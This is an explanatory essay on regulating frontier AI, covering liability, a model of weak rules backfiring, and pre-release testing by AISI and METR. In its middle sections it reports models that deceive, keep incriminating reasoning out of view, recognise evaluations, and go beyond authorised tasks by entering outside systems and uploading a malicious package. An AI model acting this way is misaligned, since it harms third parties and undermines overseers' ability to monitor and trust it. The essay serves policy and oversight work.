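A similar difficulty arises in lawsuits. In American product liability law, a component supplier is generally liable only if the component is defective or becomes defective when the manufacturer builds it into the product, or if the supplier played a substantial part in that work. Wang and colleagues note that these rules depend on a court being able to tell the component from the rest of the product. Once a company has retrained a model for its own purposes, the court may have trouble deciding who caused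 the fault.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Regulating only the product can even make it less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a mathematical model of two companies. A developer makes a general-purpose AI, and a specialist adapts it for one field. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
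2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how much performance and safety to build in, or drops out.
4. The specialist chooses how much to add, or drops out.
5. The companies share the revenue, which depends on the finished product's performance and safety.

The effect is easiest to see if safety is the only choice. In the paper's numerical example, each unit of safety in the finished product earns 1, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. If they split the revenue equally:

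developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's contribution)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (specialist's contribution)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the companies were already achieving. The developer can stop contributing and still collect half the revenue, 0.245. The specialist has to supply all 0.49 at a cost of 0.2401, which leaves it a profit of 0.0049, still better than dropping out. The product's final safety therefore falls to 0.49.

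Without the rule, the developer would have lost money by doing this, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer's share would have been 0.125. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up most of the difference.

A drop of 0.01 is small, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, in the worst case by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer does better by ignoring the rule, and safety stays at 0.5. A minimum slightly above 0.5 raises safety. In Laufer and colleagues' own calculation, the companies can renegotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces the rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, the specialist makes no profit, and final safety is again 0.49.

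Strong enough rules on both companies work much better:

| Minimum safety, with revenue split equally | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both companies earn more under the last rule than with no rule, but they could not rely on a promise to follow it voluntarily. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would do better by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. The developer would expect this and contribute less. A rule that binds both companies removes the problem, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

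Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Rules backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist and set a minimum just below the level of safety reached without regulation. In several other examples, where the rules applied only to the specialist, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

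The result depends on several assumptions. The proof covers the version with safety alone, and requires that:

- both companies receive some of the revenue
- customers pay more for a safer product
- each company's costs rise with the square of its contribution
- the specialist always complies or drops out
- each company can predict how the other will respond

Laufer and colleagues expect similar results if costs rise even more steeply. The assumption about the developer's response seems less realistic. A developer that sells one AI model to thousands of companies is unlikely to cut its safety work because Utah set a target for acne prescriptions. It might if many sectors set low standards at once, or if one customer brought in much of its revenue. Laufer and colleagues' model shows that a weak rule can backfire, but not how often it does.

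It also assumes that the specialist can fix any safety problems the developer leaves behind. A company that makes payroll software can check the software's calculations, but it usually cannot remove the underlying model's ability to break into computer networks. Even a very strict standard for payroll software would leave that ability in place for the model's other users.

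## Testing frontier models before release

Someone has to test the model itself to find out whether it can break into computer networks, preferably before thousands of companies build on it. Proposals to require such tests usually borrow from the FDA's approval process for drugs and medical devices. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 examined how well that process would suit AI, and tests run in 2026 have since produced new evidence.

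### What drug approval requires

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) defines approval regulation as the power to make a company experiment on a product before selling it, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may sell it. A drug company tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy people to check for basic toxicity, and then on patients to find out whether the drug is safe and works. The FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. After approval, the FDA can still demand more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

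Of the two main chemical laws, REACH requires data on ordinary chemicals but not approval, while TSCA now requires a finding from EPA but not tests.

Carpenter expects approval regulation to make companies run more experiments, because the regulator sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even very profitable ones want to keep the trust of the agency that will judge their next drug.

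A company might skip a test that is worth running. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from a new model but sees a 5% chance that it has a dangerous fault. Releasing a faulty model would cost the developer $300 million and everyone else $5 billion. A $20 million test would reliably find the fault.

- Without the test, the developer can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 = $80 million.
- If it runs the test and releases the model only after a clean result, it can expect 0.95 × 100 − 20 = $75 million.

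So the developer skips the test, and other people face an expected loss of $250 million. If the law requires a clean test, the developer gets $75 million by testing and nothing otherwise, so it runs the test. The example assumes a reliable test, which is the difficult part for AI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study that drew on interviews with 20 experts, compares general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. The institute recommends requiring developers to prove their models are safe before release, because risks spread from the model. It also wants existing sector agencies to approve high-risk uses separately, which would combine upstream and sector regulation.

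### What the tests of 2026 found

Tests can lead a developer to cancel a release even where no law requires testing. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developer's intentions and stays within its limits. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

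OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is good evidence that its tests mattered. But OpenAI wrote the standard itself, and a company can change its own rules. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, complained that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

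The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. The results come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

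| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

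Twelve successes in a row is strong evidence about this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. The result is weaker evidence about real companies, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also points out that the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

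AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI released it, and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. The timing is less clear for GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale by October. AISI started on its harder networks after April and needed five months for Zero Energy, so this test probably came close to the model's release or after it. Transformer cited AISI's findings on the model's behaviour in the week of the launch, so AISI had already studied it in other ways.

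OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had given the model its "Critical" rating for hacking ability. It presumably relied on the safeguards that AISI had switched off for its test. EPA faced a similar question in the methylene chloride case, where it had to decide how far to rely on respirators. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, but the risk to the public also depends on how often the safeguards work and whether anyone can steal the weights and run the model without them. A regulator would need evidence on all three before approving a release.

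Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Because of the gap, Anthropic revised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Alignment results are harder to interpret than hacking results. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, can keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning, and is unusually good at recognising when someone is evaluating it. The lower count could mean that the model misbehaves less often, or that it hides more of its misbehaviour.

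### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes long reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed parts of these reports three times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

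The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

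The argument that a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm weakens with each new release. It also depends on tests that can still measure ability. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research could no longer measure it because the company's models were scoring near the top.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change, but a regulator could hardly rely on an inspection if the inspected company could suppress the findings.

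Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next review, which returned to automated research, and shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The extra access may not explain why METR could question the threshold, because the October and November reviews covered different dangers. It probably helped, though, because outsiders can rarely dispute a company's reading of internal data they have not seen.

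### Tests that harmed outsiders

*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) reports that the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face involved hundreds of AI agents. Anthropic's models also entered outside organisations' systems in four tests. An outside partner had built all four and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

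Anthropic was slow to find all the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

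The configuration error made the incidents possible, but it does not fully explain the models' behavior. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. According to Calvin's list of complaints, the company had earlier told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later withdrew.

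AISI had a similar problem with Mythos 5, although it had connected the model to the internet on purpose. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

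Those 43 runs also show why testers need to repeat a test. The model misbehaved in about 21% of them. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

A company needs a drug regulator's permission before it gives an experimental drug to people, even in a trial. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer can connect an unreleased model to the internet without having to show that the test is safe. Requiring developers to isolate test systems would be a fairly easy remedy. But developers cannot observe how an isolated model would behave with internet access, so some tests would need a convincing imitation of the internet or very closely supervised access to the real one.

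### How a model differs from a chemical

| | Industrial chemical | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after the test | The molecule stays the same | Developers and customers can retrain it or give it new tools |
| Reaction to the test | None | It may recognise the test and behave differently |
| Dose | Measured amounts, such as milligrams | No agreed unit |
| Endpoint, the harm that the test looks for | Established ones, such as liver damage or mutations | Clear for some abilities, disputed for loss of control |
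| Time to repeat a test | Months or years for a long animal study | Hours or days for many tests |
| Number to assess | Tens of thousands | A few leading models from roughly five developers |

Chemists can estimate a new molecule's toxicity, though imperfectly, from similar molecules that have already been tested. But a model's size and training give only a rough idea of its abilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not indicate how easily its successors would do it.

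Carpenter explains the problem of endpoints with a standard formula from insurance. Over some period there are N harmful events, and each has a cost Y, so total harm is

X = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

If the costs do not depend on how often events occur, expected harm is the expected number of events multiplied by their average cost. Doctors have decades of data on both for liver damage from drugs. For AI, suppose two assessors agree that a model has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, but one expects it to cost $1 billion and the other $1 trillion. Their estimates of annual harm are $10 million and $10 billion, and no test of the model will settle which is right.

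Carpenter suggests that regulators and researchers work through imagined disasters in detail, as armed forces do in war games, because past accidents may not include the worst that can happen. He also warns against basing rules on the worst story anyone can invent. If a regulator treats the harm in one scenario as infinite, no benefit can justify releasing a model.

Carpenter lists several conditions that make approval workable for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible, knows which harms to look for, and can see that experiments took place and what they found. It also helps if the industry is small enough to supervise. It is clearer now than when he wrote that frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and training on that scale uses so much computing power that it is hard to hide.

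The product is harder to define because anyone with a model's weights can alter it cheaply. Low-rank adaptation, for instance, trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. If every altered version needs approval, the regulator will get more applications than it can review. But if altered versions need no approval, a developer could get a mild version approved and customers could restore the dangerous abilities. One compromise is to test the original model as a determined customer might alter it, with extra training and tools and without safeguards. AISI did part of this by switching the safeguards off.

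A drug that fails its trials usually does no harm if it is never sold. Refusing permission to sell a frontier model removes only some of the danger, because its developer can still use it and someone could steal it.

One good test of a model can help people in every sector. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience straight away. Hospitals, banks and power companies could all use that warning without running the test themselves.

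### Objections to compulsory testing

The usual objection is that the science is too young. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing AI companies may be premature because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

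That is a strong objection to a pass mark for alignment. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, a regulator would have to either reject models for lack of proof or accept weak proof. The objection is much weaker for hacking tests, because a model that takes over a well-defended network has demonstrated the ability being tested. A legislature could require tests of dangerous abilities now and, for the time being, require only that alignment results be published.

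Carpenter points out that the FDA began regulating before drug testing had matured, and that its requirements developed alongside the science of pharmacology. He suggests that governments could start with registration and incident reports, then use what they learn to decide whether to also require approval. But a severe accident could happen while they are still learning. The FDA's methods also took most of a century to develop, while AI developers release new models every few months.

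Reviewing a model before release delays it, but a fixed set of ability tests would delay it far less than a full review of the developer's safety argument. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. METR's two later reviews came out 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published its report, and waits that long would take up more than a third of a six-month release cycle. EPA's reviews of new chemicals take far longer.

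Postponing the tests until after release would save time, but companies often fail to finish studies once their product is on sale. Carpenter cites a survey of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised (31%).

Critics also worry that a pass would create a false sense of safety. How much a pass should reassure people depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and safe models always pass. If the test catches 70% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 3.2% chance of being dangerous:

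0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.032

That is much better than 10%. But if dangerous models recognise the test and only 10% of them fail it, the figure is 9.1%, and the regulator has learned almost nothing from it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its analysis that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A regulator can reduce false confidence by publishing what it tested, under what conditions and how often, and by repeating the tests as models gain new tools. It should also treat a model's failures as weaker evidence than its successes. Breaking into a network shows that a model has the ability, whereas a failed attempt may mean that it lacks the ability, needs better tools or is holding back.

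### Who should run the tests, and who should pay

Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, but they also profit from a good result. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, argues that competition pushes every frontier company, even those whose staff take the dangers seriously, to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging.

Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks, and Anthropic has committed to the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI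 companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Benton is moving from Anthropic to METR.

METR's findings have been quite critical despite its closeness to the industry, and it would be difficult to find qualified evaluators with no industry connections. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because AI developers can dismiss METR, unlike a bank's government supervisor. Bank supervision also operates on a larger scale, with more than 60,000 examiners employed by American government agencies in 2022, according to Carpenter.

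Voluntary access can still produce useful results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. METR could therefore ask four competitors the same questions, which none of them could have done alone. A law could require companies to give that access and prevent them from withdrawing it.

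Zero Energy's design time and running costs suggest that a public body should build the most demanding tests. Designing the network took five months, but 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to only about $2,000 in model use, so the finished test is cheap to try on another developer's model. A public body can also keep the details secret, so that developers cannot train their models to pass. Developers could run the routine tests themselves, and inspectors could repeat a sample.

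The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends compulsory industry fees, so that evaluators do not depend on contracts with the companies they judge. Equal fees would burden the smallest developers most, so fees should be proportional to revenue. Developers should also pay them every year, so that the regulator does not lose income when it falls behind, as EPA did.
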